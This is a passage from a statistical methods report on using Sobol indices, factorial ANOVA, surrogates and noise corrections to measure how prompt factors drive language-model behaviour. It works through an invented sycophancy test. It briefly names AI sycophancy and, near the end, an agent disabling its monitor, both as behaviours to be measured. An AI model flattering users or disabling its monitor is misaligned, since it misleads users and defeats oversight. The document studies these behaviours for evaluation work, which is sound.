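The estimator works because $B$ and the hybrid share only the draw for factor $j$. The average product of their rates is therefore $f_0^2$ plus the variance of the factor's conditional averages. $A$ and $B$ share no draws, so the average product of their rates is $f_0^2$. Subtracting the second average from the first leaves the first-order variance.

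The R package described in *sensobol* (Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues, 2022) uses this pair of estimators by default to compute Sobol indices. The pair needs $N(d+2)$ runs for $d$ factors: $N$ for $A$, $N$ for $B$ and $N$ for each of the $d$ hybrids. For example, *SSRCA* (2025) varied ten parameters of a simulation with $N = 512$, which took 512 × 12 = 6,144 runs.

Estimating second-order indices raises the number of evaluations of $f$ to $N(2d+2)$, because it also requires hybrids that copy $B$ and take one column from $A$. The copy of $B$ with column $j$ from $A$ and the copy of $A$ with column $l$ from $B$ agree only in factors $j$ and $l$, so the average product of their rates includes the variance that belongs to that pair. If $f$ is random, the tester can average $K$ repeats in each row, as *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) does, but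 this takes $K$ times as many evaluations.

The number of levels doesn't affect the number of rows. With $N = 512$, the 12-factor test of Järviniemi and colleagues, which has millions of configurations, would take 7,168 runs. The test of Ping and colleagues, which has 48 configurations, would take 3,072 runs, an average of 64 per configuration. Running each of the 48 once would give every index exactly, so pick-freeze makes little sense for a test that small.

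A random redraw of a two-level factor also returns the same level half the time, which wastes the hybrid run because its row duplicates the one in $A$. When estimating total indices, the tester can avoid this by always switching to a different level, chosen with equal probability, and multiplying the average squared change by $(L-1)/L$, where $L$ is the number of equally weighted levels.

These estimates can be imprecise even when the rates are noise-free. In the invented test with $N = 512$, or 2,560 runs, the standard error would be about 0.06 for framing's total index of 0.80 and about 0.13 for its first-order index of 0.49. Saltelli's formula multiplies each difference by a raw rate, which adds a lot of variation when the mean rate is far from zero. Subtracting the overall mean from every rate first would cut the standard error of the first-order index to about 0.05.

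Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, compared eight of the many formulas for the total index, using 10 to 1,000 runs on randomly generated functions with 3 to 100 inputs. Jansen's formula was among the best both at ranking inputs and at approximating the true indices. The comparison was itself a sensitivity analysis, and some of its factors, such as the sampling method and the type of input distribution, were unordered. Puy and colleagues numbered the options for these factors and drew each number with equal probability. A tester could handle personas or answer formats the same way. Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2020), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, found that sampling schemes with two base tables work better than those with three or more.

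### Intervals, impossible values and software

The usual way to put an interval around a pick-freeze estimate is the *bootstrap*. The tester draws $N$ row numbers at random with replacement, takes those rows from $A$, $B$ and every hybrid, and recalculates the indices. Repeating this many times shows how much the indices vary. Rows with the same number have to stay together because the estimators compare them. SALib's *Concise API Reference*, the documentation of a widely used Python package, gives a default of 100 resamples.

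The intervals can be wide. In an example in *sensobol* with eight inputs and 10,240 runs, the largest first-order index was 0.72, with a 95% interval from 0.59 to 0.86. The same input had a total index of 0.80, with an interval from 0.73 to 0.87. The input does interact with others, but the overlapping intervals don't make that clear. A bootstrap interval for the difference between the two indices would test for interaction more directly.

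Estimated shares of variance can be negative, even though true shares can't. One second-order index in *sensobol* was −0.014 after 114,688 runs, with an interval from −0.032 to 0.004. Many estimators subtract one average from another, so when the true index is near zero, sampling error can push the estimate below zero. In the invented test with 512 rows, the true first-order index for the order factor is zero and its estimate would have a standard error of about 0.04, so the estimate would be negative about half the time. Testers should report negative estimates with their intervals. Replacing them with zero biases the estimates upward, and this bias can add up over many small terms.

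*Saltelli Algorithm*, a short university note, presents Jansen's formula, which uses squared differences, alongside an older one based on products. A sum of squares can't be negative, so Jansen's estimate of the total index can't be either. The estimate can exceed 1, though, and when $f$ is random, the squared differences include the noise.

A dummy factor, which has no effect on the output, is a useful check because its estimated indices measure the method's own error. In a population model that Puy and colleagues analysed with their package, the growth rate had a first-order index of 0.03, below the dummy's upper limit of about 0.05, but a total index of 0.75. The growth rate therefore had a large effect, almost entirely through interactions with other factors.

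A first-order index well above the total index for the same factor is another warning sign. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which scores how efficiently organisations use language models, reports a first-order index of 0.69 and a total index of 0.48 for one of its metrics. It attributes this to correlated inputs, which violate the estimator's assumption of independence. Prompt factors can become dependent when a tester drops combinations that make no sense, such as a layperson who mentions "my patients".

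SALib implements pick-freeze sampling, Morris screening and the Fourier method, and *sensobol* and *sensitivity* offer similar methods in R. None of these packages needs access to the language model, because the tester exports the list of configurations, runs the evaluation and passes the rates back. For factorial designs, ordinary ANOVA software is enough.

### Running a fraction of the configurations

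A *fractional factorial design* runs a carefully chosen subset of the full design. With two-level factors, one way to halve the work is to keep only the configurations whose codes multiply to +1. In the invented test, these are:

| F | P | O | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | + | 0.19 |
| − | + | − | 0.13 |
| + | − | − | 0.31 |
| + | + | + | 0.57 |

Every factor is still balanced, with two configurations at each level. The average rate is 0.44 when the user states the claim with conviction and 0.16 when the user phrases it as a question. The estimated coefficient for framing is half the difference, or 0.14, but the true coefficient is 0.10.

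The extra 0.04 is the interaction between persona and order. In these four configurations, the code for framing always equals the product of the codes for persona and order, so no analysis can separate the effect of framing from that interaction, and the estimate is their sum. This is called *aliasing*. Option order is likewise aliased with the interaction between framing and persona, so its coefficient is 0.08 instead of zero. In the ANOVA, order would account for 22% of the variance between these configurations, although its average effect is zero.

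The four omitted configurations would give the differences, 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06 for framing and 0 − 0.08 = −0.08 for order, instead of the sums. Running them too separates the effects, but that requires the full design.

With more factors, a tester can run only a fraction of the configurations and still separate single-factor effects from pairwise interactions. With five two-level factors, keeping the 16 configurations whose codes multiply to +1 aliases each single-factor effect with a four-factor interaction and each pairwise interaction with a three-factor interaction. With ten factors, a well-chosen 128 of the 1,024 configurations keeps all ten single-factor effects and all 45 pairwise interactions separate. The estimates are accurate if interactions among three or more factors are small. The design can't fully test that assumption, and any total index calculated from its results leaves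 out those interactions.

*Latin hypercube sampling* was developed for numerical inputs. It divides each input's range into $N$ equal slices and puts one of the $N$ sample points in each slice. When the slices are converted to a factor's levels, every level appears in the right proportion, so with 40 configurations and four user roles, each role appears ten times. But the method doesn't control combinations of levels, so a nurse who cites several fabricated sources might appear in five configurations or in none. The factors' effects are then partly mixed, and the tester needs a regression to separate them.

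Unbalanced data raise a related problem for ANOVA. Type III sums of squares measure what each factor adds once all the other terms are in the model. When the data are unbalanced, these sums need not add up to the total, so they only approximate Sobol indices. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political bias in language models, used Type III sums in an ANOVA of political coordinates calculated from the models' answers. Its factors included language, instruction wording, persona and answer key.

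### Fitting a surrogate

A *surrogate*, or metamodel, is a statistical model that takes little compute to run and predicts the rate for any configuration. The tester runs a random sample of configurations, fits the surrogate to the results and then decomposes the surrogate's predictions. *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels* (2019) contrasts this with direct Monte Carlo estimation, which is relatively robust but needs many runs. A surrogate can need fewer runs because each one helps to estimate every term, whereas a run on a pick-freeze hybrid mainly gives information about one factor. However, the indices describe the surrogate, so they are only as accurate as its fit.

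The simplest surrogate is a regression with a term for each factor and each pair of factors. For equally weighted two-level factors, it is the Walsh–Fourier expansion without the higher-order terms, so its squared coefficients give the indices. Ten factors need 56 coefficients: one for the mean, ten for single factors and 45 for pairs. A factor with $L$ levels needs $L-1$ coefficients, so the four factors of Ping and colleagues need 25, compared with 48 for a model with every interaction.

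The tester should have several times as many configurations as coefficients. Otherwise the estimated coefficients will be erratic, and their squares will be too large on average because errors in opposite directions don't cancel when squared. Penalised regression, which shrinks small coefficients towards zero, helps when there are many terms and few of them matter. The tester should also hold back some configurations and check how well the surrogate predicts them. In the invented test, a regression with only single-factor terms could explain at most 61% of the variance, and a poor fit on the held-back configurations would show that terms were missing.

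Many studies of prompt effects use logistic regression. Its coefficients describe log-odds rather than rates, so their squares aren't Sobol indices of the rate. Logistic regression can also serve as a surrogate, but the tester has to convert its predictions into rates for every configuration and then decompose the variance of those rates.

*Polynomial chaos expansion* writes the function as a sum of polynomials that are orthogonal under the factors' weights, so the indices again come from squared coefficients. For equally weighted two-level factors, this is the Walsh–Fourier expansion. The method is more useful for numerical factors such as temperature or conversation length, where a few low-degree polynomials may describe the curve. If a factor's levels have no natural order, a low-degree fit depends on how the tester numbers them. Including enough polynomials to fit any pattern removes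 this dependence, but the result is then the same as ordinary regression with one indicator per level.

A *random forest* can model interactions that the analyst hasn't specified. It averages many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits the configurations into groups and predicts the average rate in each final group. In 2014, Frank Hutter, Holger Hoos and Kevin Leyton-Brown showed how to calculate a functional ANOVA directly from the trees. They wanted to know which settings of a learning algorithm affect its performance. Like prompt factors, those settings often have values with no natural order.

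Suppose a tree splits the invented test by persona and then splits the expert configurations by framing. It predicts 0.25 for users with no stated background, 0.17 for experts who ask a question and 0.53 for experts who speak with conviction. Half of all configurations have no stated background, so the tree's average for conviction is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.53 = 0.39. Its average for a question is 0.21, and the true averages are 0.40 for conviction and 0.20 for a question. Computing the tree's averages requires no further sampling, because each group is weighted by its share of the configurations.

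This tree attributes 43% of the variance to framing, 13% to persona and 43% to their interaction. The true shares are 49%, 12% and 31%. The remaining 8% comes from the interaction between persona and order, which the tree omits because it never splits on order. A forest of deeper trees would usually do better, but with few runs it can still miss weak interactions.

### Morris screening and the Fourier method

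*Morris screening* finds factors that hardly matter with few runs. It starts from a random configuration, changes each factor once in turn, and repeats this sequence from many starting points. For each factor, it gives the mean change, the mean absolute change (called $\mu^*$) and the standard deviation, which is large when there are interactions or a curved response. Each sequence takes $d+1$ runs for $d$ factors, so 20 sequences with 12 factors would take 260. For order in the invented test, the mean change is zero and $\mu^*$ is 0.08, so its positive and negative effects cancel. The method works well with two-level factors.

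Morris screening is poorly suited to unordered factors with more than two levels because it places the levels on a numerical grid and moves a fixed distance along it. On SALib's default four-level grid, the standard jump covers two positions. If the roles are listed as physician, nurse, student and layperson, the method compares physicians with students and nurses with laypeople, but never physicians with nurses. Changing the order can change the comparisons, and possibly the ranking of factors. Morris screening also doesn't give variance shares, so it can help a tester choose factors for a later variance decomposition but can't replace it.

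The *Fourier amplitude sensitivity test* (FAST) makes each factor oscillate at its own frequency over a sequence of runs. If the output oscillates strongly at a factor's frequency or its multiples, called harmonics, the factor has a large first-order index. Smooth responses to numerical inputs concentrate their variation in the lowest harmonics, but abrupt jumps between categories spread it over many. By default, SALib adds up only the first four, so the estimate for a categorical factor depends on the arbitrary order in which its levels are listed. For a factor with two low-rate and two high-rate levels, four harmonics capture about 90% of the factor's variance if the low levels come first, but about 66% if low and high alternate. SALib also warns that its bootstrap intervals for FAST are unreliable, and Puy and colleagues note that Monte Carlo methods and surrogates have mostly replaced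 it.

### Sobol indices in research on language models

Searches of arXiv and the web found no published behavioural evaluation that runs a Sobol estimator on prompt factors. Several studies use Sobol indices on language models, but for other purposes.

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) apply a version of Jansen's formula to components inside two small language models, GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They give the model a prompt such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" and replace one component's output with its output from a different prompt. Their index is the average squared change this causes in the model's preference for the right answer, divided by twice the variance of that preference across prompts. They compute a second index by setting the output to zero instead. When GPT-2 small recalled facts, the replacement index ranked one early component first out of 24, while three standard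 importance measures ranked it between ninth and thirteenth.

These indices show which components carry information, not which features of a prompt change behaviour. One experiment comes closer to showing the latter. The index for the early component was 0.214 when the two prompts differed in both subject and relation (such as citizenship), but 0.081 when they shared the relation. The replacement prompts come from a set of similar prompts instead of an independent draw, so the index only approximates a Sobol index. Guo and colleagues treat any value above 1 as a sign that the approximation has failed.

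*COCKATIEL* (2023) extracts concepts from a text classifier's activations, varies the strength of each and uses Jansen's estimator to rank their influence on the classification. *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues* (2024), Jourdan's doctoral thesis on fairness, uses the same approach to find and remove concepts that help predict a person's sensitive attributes. In *Automatic Speech Recognition Advancements for Indigenous Languages of the Americas* (2024), the factors are training settings for speech recognition in Quechua, Guarani and three other languages.

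Research on prompts often uses "sensitivity" in a different sense. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) define it in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* as the absolute change in the average outcome after one change to the setup. They had pairs of GPT-5.2 agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plain persona and 23.0% with a more descriptive version of the same persona, a difference of 75.2 points. Against four fixed strategies, the same rewording changed cooperation by 27.1 points on average, so its effect depends strongly on the opponent.

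If the two personas had equal weight, the difference of 75.2 points in games between two agents would correspond to a first-order variance of 0.752² / 4 = 0.14. Calculating a Sobol index would also require the total variance across all the factors. Ye and colleagues' data don't provide this total, because they varied the persona format, the description of the game and the presentation of the agents' memory one at a time.

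The lack of Sobol estimators in behavioural evaluations may matter less than it seems. Most prompt studies have a few factors with a few levels each, so a full factorial design and a classical ANOVA give the same indices with fewer runs. Pick-freeze is more useful when there are too many configurations to run them all and the tester wants total indices without assuming that high-order interactions are small.

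### Matching the estimator to the test

The ranges in this table are rough, since the right choice also depends on the cost of a run.

| Estimator | Number of factors | Levels per factor | Interest in interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full factorial with ANOVA | Up to about 6 | A few, ordered or not | All interactions, exactly |
| Fractional factorial with ANOVA | About 5 to 15 | Mostly two | Pairs, if the design keeps them separate |
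| Random or Latin hypercube sample with regression | About 5 to 20 | A few; more levels need more runs | Pairs, or other terms chosen in advance |
| Random sample with a random forest | About 5 to 30 | Any | Interactions not known in advance; may miss weak ones |
| Pick-freeze (Saltelli and Jansen) | About 8 or more | Any, including numerical ranges | Total indices of any order; pairs at nearly double the cost |
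| Morris screening | 10 or more | Two, or ordered | Only a sign that they may exist |
| FAST | About 5 to 15 | Numerical ranges | Total indices, but not specific pairs |

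## How many model calls does an analysis need?

A deterministic simulator needs only one run per configuration, because repeating the run would give the same output. When a scorer marks each language model response yes or no, one call gives only a 0 or a 1, so the tester has to estimate the rate of yes marks from repeated calls. If the true rate is 0.27, estimating it with a standard error of 0.03 takes about 220 calls, and halving the standard error takes four times as many.

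In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) point out that one reply from before a rewording and one from after can't show whether the rewording mattered, since the two may differ by chance. Variance decomposition has the same problem because it uses squared differences, and chance differences don't cancel when squared.

### Splitting the variance of a single answer

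The variance of a single score has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(f) + \mathrm{E}[\sigma^2(x)]$$

The total variance of a single response's score is the sum of the variance between configurations, which the Sobol indices divide among the factors, and the sampling noise $\sigma^2(x)$ within a configuration, averaged over configurations. For a yes-or-no score with rate $p$ in a given configuration, the noise is $p(1-p)$.

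In the invented sycophancy test, the overall rate is 0.30, so a single answer has a variance of 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. Differences between configurations account for 0.0205 of this, and the other 0.1895, or 90%, is the residual from the earlier ANOVA. The calculations below treat the whole residual as noise, which is valid even if items differ, as long as each call draws a new item at random.

Averaging $K$ calls divides the noise variance by $K$. With ten calls per configuration, the noise variance of each average is 0.019, nearly as large as the variance the tester wants to decompose.

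### How noise biases the indices

In Jansen's estimator of the total index, every squared difference includes the noise of both runs. With one call per run, this noise adds 0.1895 to both the numerator for order (0.0016) and the denominator (0.0205). The estimate converges to 0.1911 / 0.21 = 0.91, although the true total index is 0.0016 / 0.0205 = 0.08.

Saltelli's estimator of the first-order index multiplies the results of separate runs. Their noise is independent, so it averages out of the product and the numerator stays unbiased. The denominator is still too large, so the estimated index is too small. The table gives the values that both estimators approach as the number of rows grows.

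| Index | True value | 1 call per run | 10 calls per run | 100 calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing, first-order | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Framing, total | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Persona, total | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Order, total | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

A tester who made one call per run would conclude that all three factors have very large effects, almost entirely through interactions. Even with 100 calls per run, the total index for order is twice its true value. Adding rows doesn't reduce the bias, because it is the same in every row.

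The first-order numerator is unbiased only if every run uses fresh calls. Evaluation software often saves replies and reuses them when the same prompt comes up again. In a test with eight configurations this would happen constantly, and the analysis would then treat the noise in a saved reply as a real effect of its configuration.

A full factorial design has a milder version of the problem. With ten replicates in each of the eight cells (80 calls), noise adds an average of 0.1895 / 80 = 0.0024 to the estimated variance of each of the seven terms, which raises their expected total from 0.0205 to 0.0371. Order's true main effect is zero, but it would appear to explain about 6% of the variance, and its total index would be about 0.30.

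### Removing the bias

The most direct correction is to estimate the noise variance and subtract it. The estimate is half the average squared difference between the scores from two calls with the same item and configuration. For yes-or-no scores, this is half the fraction of pairs that disagree. In the invented test, 37.9% of pairs would disagree, so the estimate would be 0.1895.

Kotlyarov and Prikhodko (2018), in *Calibration of Sobol indices estimates in case of noisy output*, express the correction in terms of the indices themselves. They add a dummy input that changes nothing except the random draw, and estimate its total index $T_t$ along with the others. Writing $S'_j$ and $T'_j$ for the uncorrected indices, the corrected ones are

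$$S_j = \frac{S'_j}{1 - T_t}, \qquad T_j = \frac{T'_j - T_t}{1 - T_t}$$

With one call per run in the invented test, $T_t$ is 0.1895 / 0.21 = 0.902. The total index for order becomes (0.910 − 0.902) / 0.098 = 0.08, which is correct. Kotlyarov and Prikhodko assume that the noise behaves the same way in every configuration. Yes-or-no scores violate this assumption because their noise variance, $p(1-p)$, changes with the rate. The formulas still hold because they require only that the noise average to zero in each configuration, which it always does when $f$ is the average rate.

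The correction removes the bias but makes the estimates less stable, because dividing by 0.098 multiplies any error in the raw index by about ten. In Kotlyarov and Prikhodko's own tests on simple functions, the corrected indices had much less bias but varied more, though they varied less as the sample grew.

The tester also has to subtract the noise from both the numerator and the denominator. With ten calls per run, correcting only the denominator would give order a total index of 1.00, which is worse than no correction.

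Another approach is to split the replicates so that no call is multiplied by itself. In a factorial design, the tester can estimate each coefficient twice, from separate halves of the calls, and multiply the two estimates. If the true coefficient is zero, the product is as likely to be negative as positive and averages to zero.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a version that uses every pair of distinct replicates. Suppose three of ten replies are sycophantic. Squaring the observed rate gives 0.09, but the squared rate overestimates $p^2$ on average. The fraction of ordered pairs in which both replies are sycophantic, (3 × 2) / (10 × 9) = 0.067, is an unbiased estimate. For a single cell, subtracting the estimated noise from the squared rate gives exactly the same result.

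Wang tested the correction on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using five answers per problem to estimate how much the true gap between two models varies from problem to problem. Without a correction, the typical error was about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems. Wang also warns against estimating noise from the scatter of overall scores across repeated runs. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, that estimate had about 500 times the variance of one based on repeated answers to each question.

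Engineers who simulate radiation face the same choice, because their programs track particles that move at random. Clements, Geraci and colleagues (2024), in *A variance deconvolution estimator for efficient uncertainty quantification*, found that subtracting the noise was more accurate than running enough particles to make it negligible, given the same amount of computation. In one reactor problem in Clements (2024), *Uncertainty Quantification and Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods*, subtraction reduced the computation needed by a factor of 50. The two methods can also be used together. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* averages its repeated simulations, then subtracts the noise that remains.

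Some researchers instead treat the random seed, the number that determines the random draws, as one more factor. The model then becomes a deterministic function of the prompt and the seed, and the ordinary estimators apply. *Sensitivity Analysis in the Presence of Intrinsic Stochasticity* (2023) objects that a seed is an imagined variable with no meaningful distance between its values. Many language model providers also don't let users fix the seed. Even when they do, using the same seed with two different prompts applies the same random numbers to different lists of probable words, so it holds nothing meaningful constant.

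*Efficient computation of Sobol' indices for stochastic models* (2016) computes a separate set of indices for each random realisation and averages the sets. The result is different from the indices of the average rates. In the invented test, one realisation is a table of eight zeros and ones, and most of its variance is noise that looks like interaction.

### A budget for six factors

Suppose a tester has 50 scenarios and six factors, such as framing, persona and answer format, with three levels each. Suppose also that the overall rate is 0.30, so a single answer has a variance of 0.21. Differences between configurations account for 0.02 of this, differences between scenarios for 0.03 and sampling noise for 0.16. For simplicity, each scenario shifts the rate by the same amount in every configuration.

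Full crossing takes 3⁶ × 50 = 36,450 calls, one for each scenario in each of the 729 configurations. Each configuration gets 50 calls, so its rate is uncertain by about 0.06. The indices are much more precise, because each call contributes to the estimate of every effect. A factor with no effect would have a total index of about 0.09 before correction. After correction, the standard error of a strong factor's total index would be about 0.03, and this requires no assumption about which interactions among the six factors exist.

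With one call per cell, sampling noise can't be separated from any interaction between scenarios and factors. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how rewording affects benchmark scores, also uses one run per item and prompt variant. It therefore can't estimate run-to-run variation separately, and assumes that this variation is negligible under nearly deterministic settings. Repeating a random 2,000 of the 36,450 calls would make such an assumption unnecessary.

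Pick-freeze with scenario as a seventh factor and $N$ = 1,000 takes 1,000 × (7 + 2) = 9,000 calls. With yes-or-no answers, each row contributes a squared difference of either 0 or 1, and most of the 1s come from noise, which takes another 1,000 calls to estimate. After correcting for this noise, the standard error of a factor's total-effect variance is about 0.009, nearly half of the 0.02 that all six factors explain together.

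Reducing that error to 0.001 would take roughly 800,000 single calls. Making ten calls per run would cut the total to between about 40,000 and 190,000 calls, depending on the size of the effect, which is still more than full crossing needs. Pick-freeze works well for simulators because their outputs have little or no noise, but a yes-or-no answer from a language model is close to the worst case.

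A regression with single-factor and pairwise terms has 73 coefficients: one for the mean, 12 for the six factors and 60 for the 15 pairs. At 50 calls per coefficient, the tester needs 3,650 calls, each with a random configuration and a random scenario. The tester then subtracts the noise and estimates the share of the variance between configurations that each term explains. The standard error of that share would be three to seven percentage points for terms that explain between a tenth and half of the variance, and under one point for terms that explain almost none.

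| Design | Calls | What it estimates | Standard error of a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full crossing | 36,450 | Every interaction among the six factors | About 3 points for a large total index |
| Pick-freeze, $N$ = 1,000 | 9,000, plus 1,000 repeats | First-order and total indices, including scenario | About 45 points |
| Regression | 3,650 | Single factors and pairs | 3 to 7 points for larger effects |

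The regression gives the most information per call here if interactions among three or more factors are small. The tester can check this by repeating a few hundred calls. If the regression's residual variance is clearly larger than the variance between repeats, the regression is missing something, which could be a three-factor interaction or a difference between scenarios. Adding every three-factor term takes another 160 coefficients. Letting each scenario have its own average takes 49, and letting the effect of every factor differ by scenario takes 588 more. With that many coefficients, full crossing or a model that treats scenarios as a random sample makes more sense.

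### Replicates or new configurations?

For a fixed number of calls, a regression does best when almost every call uses a new combination of configuration and scenario. Suppose the tester makes $T$ calls in total, with $K$ at each combination. The variance of an estimated coefficient is then proportional to

$$\frac{K\tau^2 + \sigma^2}{T}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the sampling noise and $\tau^2$ is the variance from everything the regression leaves out, such as differences between scenarios. Replicates reduce only the noise. With $\tau^2$ = 0.03 and $\sigma^2$ = 0.16, making ten calls at each combination instead of one would require 2.4 times as many calls for the same precision. Replicates can still be worthwhile if they are much cheaper, as they may be when the prompt is long and the provider charges less for text that it has already processed.

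A few replicates are always useful for measuring noise. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a factorial study of training choices for small language models, first used one training run per configuration. This left as many coefficients as observations and no direct estimate of noise. A common workaround infers the noise from the spread of the estimated effects, assuming that most of them are zero. It gave an estimate of 0.0102 units of loss, but the standard deviation between repeated runs was only 0.0036. Small real effects can inflate the workaround's estimate, and a tester who relies on it may then dismiss those effects as noise.

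Pick-freeze estimators need more replicates, especially without a noise correction. Kouye and Mazo (2022), in *Regularizing nested Monte Carlo Sobol' index estimators*, give the value that an uncorrected first-order index approaches when the number of replicates $K$ stays fixed and the number of configurations grows:

$$S_j \times \frac{K\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}{K\,\mathrm{Var}(f) + \mathrm{E}[\sigma^2(x)]}$$

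In one of Kouye and Mazo's examples, a factor has a true index of 0.80 and the noise variance is five times the variance between configurations. With five replicates, the formula gives 0.40 no matter how many configurations the analyst runs. They conclude that the number of replicates should grow with the cube root of the budget, so an analyst with 1,000 times the budget should use ten times as many replicates.

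They also give a formula for the exact number, but it depends on the units of the score. Recording rates as percentages instead of fractions would change the answer by a factor of several hundred. Their pilot estimate of the noise leaves out the factor of one half, so it is twice as large as it should be. The growth rate is more useful. It applies to uncorrected estimates, because once the analyst subtracts the noise, a small fixed number of replicates no longer causes bias.

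Replicates needn't be spread evenly across configurations, either. *Replication or exploration?* (2017) argues that an even spread leaves plenty of room for improvement, and develops a rule for deciding at each step whether to repeat an old configuration or try a new one. For yes-or-no scores, the variance per call is highest, at 0.25, when a configuration's rate is 50%, and falls to about 0.01 when the rate is 1%.

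When a second model scores the replies, the tester must also choose between generating more replies and scoring the same replies again. On *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), the variance from generating new replies was 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance from rescoring, depending on the model under test. The benchmark therefore keeps a fixed panel of three judges and generates more replies instead of rescoring the same ones. A single judge or a vaguer scoring guide could change that ratio.

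### How noisy are real evaluations?

A large residual in a published decomposition often includes interactions as well as sampling noise. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) analysed 12,933 replies about 20 brands in eight languages, collected from three providers with 15 prompts. In a mixed model, language accounted for 26.5% of the variance in sentiment scores, brand for 1.5% and the residual for 69.3%. The model had no interaction terms, so the residual contains every interaction between language, brand, provider and prompt, as well as the run-to-run noise.

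The first version of the paper, from July 2026, also separated out the noise, using three prompts that Żatuchin had repeated about five times in each cell. From this it recommended how to divide a budget between repeats and prompts. The revised version withdraws both the noise estimate and the recommendation. The three prompts ask for different things, such as a description or a recommendation, so they don't represent a larger set of wordings. The scores also don't suit the statistical model well, because an automatic classifier produced them and 92% are exactly zero.

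*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) has a more direct estimate. It used GPT-5-mini to simulate survey respondents with described characteristics. The variance these characteristics left unexplained was 0.147, relative to the variance among human respondents. When the same simulated respondents answered again, the variance between their repeated answers was 0.098, about two-thirds of that residual. The share ranged from 54.5% to 74.9% across survey outcomes. The two variances come from different samples, so the split is approximate, but it suggests that about a third of the residual was not variation between repeated answers.

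The number of repeated runs that a test needs depends on the differences it is meant to detect. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) counted the brands that models named in reply to 250 questions. The variance between cells, which are combinations of model and question, was about five times the variance between repeated runs. Żatuchin suggests running a pilot, then setting the number of runs per cell to four times the variance between runs divided by the variance between cells. With that many runs, 80% of the variance between cell averages reflects real differences between cells. For the 250 questions, the rule gave less than one run per cell.

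For five versions of a single question about gifts, the differences were so small compared with the noise that the data couldn't show how many runs were needed. For the invented sycophancy test, the rule gives 4 × 0.1895 / 0.0205, or 37 calls per configuration. Żatuchin's numbers need some caution because the first version of the paper contained results from synthetic data, which the second version corrects, and a company affiliated with the author sells a product that uses the method.

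### Temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes most sampling noise, so the analysis needs far fewer calls, but it also changes the function that the tester is measuring. Wang notes that lowering the temperature changes the expected score, whereas averaging preserves it.

Suppose each answer in the invented test is a single word and all items behave alike. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so rates below 0.5 become 0 and rates above 0.5 become 1. Only the +++ cell, at 0.57, is above 0.5, so the new table has seven zeros and a one. Each of its seven terms explains 14% of the variance, and each of the three factors has a total index of 0.57. Order now looks as important as framing, although its total index at normal temperature is 0.08. With many varied items, the change would be less extreme because different items would cross the 0.5 threshold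 in different configurations.

Mixing temperatures within one decomposition causes a related problem. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) estimates sampling noise from ten seeds with one wording, and the effect of wording from 30 variants at temperature zero. The second estimate measures how wording changes the most probable answer, so the two aren't components of the same total variance.

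Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical replies. Żatuchin cites earlier work that traced the remaining variation to floating-point rounding, request batching on the server and hardware differences. Repeating a few calls will show how much variation remains.

### Reading the probabilities directly

A language model computes a probability for every possible next word before it draws one. If the answer is a single letter and the provider reveals these probabilities, the tester can read the rate for that item from one call. Estimating a rate of 0.27 with a standard error of 0.01 by repeated sampling would take almost 2,000 calls.

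For the six-factor test, this would remove the 0.16 of sampling noise and leave only the differences between configurations and scenarios. Pick-freeze would become practical again because its squared differences would no longer be mostly noise. The tester should add up the probabilities of different ways of writing the same answer, such as a letter with and without a space before it, and check how much probability falls outside the listed options.

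The method works in only a narrow range of cases. Some providers don't return probabilities, or return them only for the most probable words. Long replies have no single word that decides the score. If a model reasons before it answers, the final probability depends on the reasoning it happened to produce, so the tester still has to sample several chains of reasoning. When the reasoning determines the answer, every final probability will be close to 0 or 1, and reading these probabilities will save almost no model calls. A forced choice between letters may also measure something different from what the model does in open conversation.

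A judge model's probabilities are sometimes easier to get. If the judge answers yes or no, using its probability of "yes" instead of a sampled verdict removes the noise from sampling the verdict, but not the noise from generating the reply it judges.

### Rare behaviours

Some of the behaviours that matter most for safety occur in fewer than one call in a thousand. At a rate of 0.1%, the 36,450 calls in the full crossing would produce about 36 cases, so at least 693 of the 729 configurations would have none. A configuration with no cases in 50 calls could still have a true rate of almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

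When a behaviour is rare, noise can be much larger than the variance between configurations. With 50 calls per configuration and a rate of 0.1%, the noise variance of a configuration's average is 0.00002. If the true rates were 0 in half the configurations and 0.2% in the rest, the variance between them would be 0.000001, a twentieth of the noise variance. The estimated noise in a configuration with no cases is zero, so the tester should average the noise estimates over all configurations before subtracting noise from the observed variance. Giving configurations with no cases more weight, as if their rates had been measured exactly, would bias the result.

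Pooling gives each level of a three-level factor 12,150 calls, or about 12 cases. A level that doubled the rate would produce about 24, a difference of two standard errors. These counts are enough to suggest a large main effect but far too small to divide the variance among interactions.

The tester can instead look for configurations where the behaviour is more common and sample those more heavily, then reduce their weight in the analysis to compensate. This works only if the initial search finds such configurations. A graded score, such as how far an agent got towards disabling its monitor, can also provide information from calls in which the full behaviour never occurs. The variance shares then describe the graded score, and may differ from those for the full behaviour because a factor that often leads an agent to take the first step may have little effect on whether it finishes.

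## How do variance shares become error bars and better test designs?

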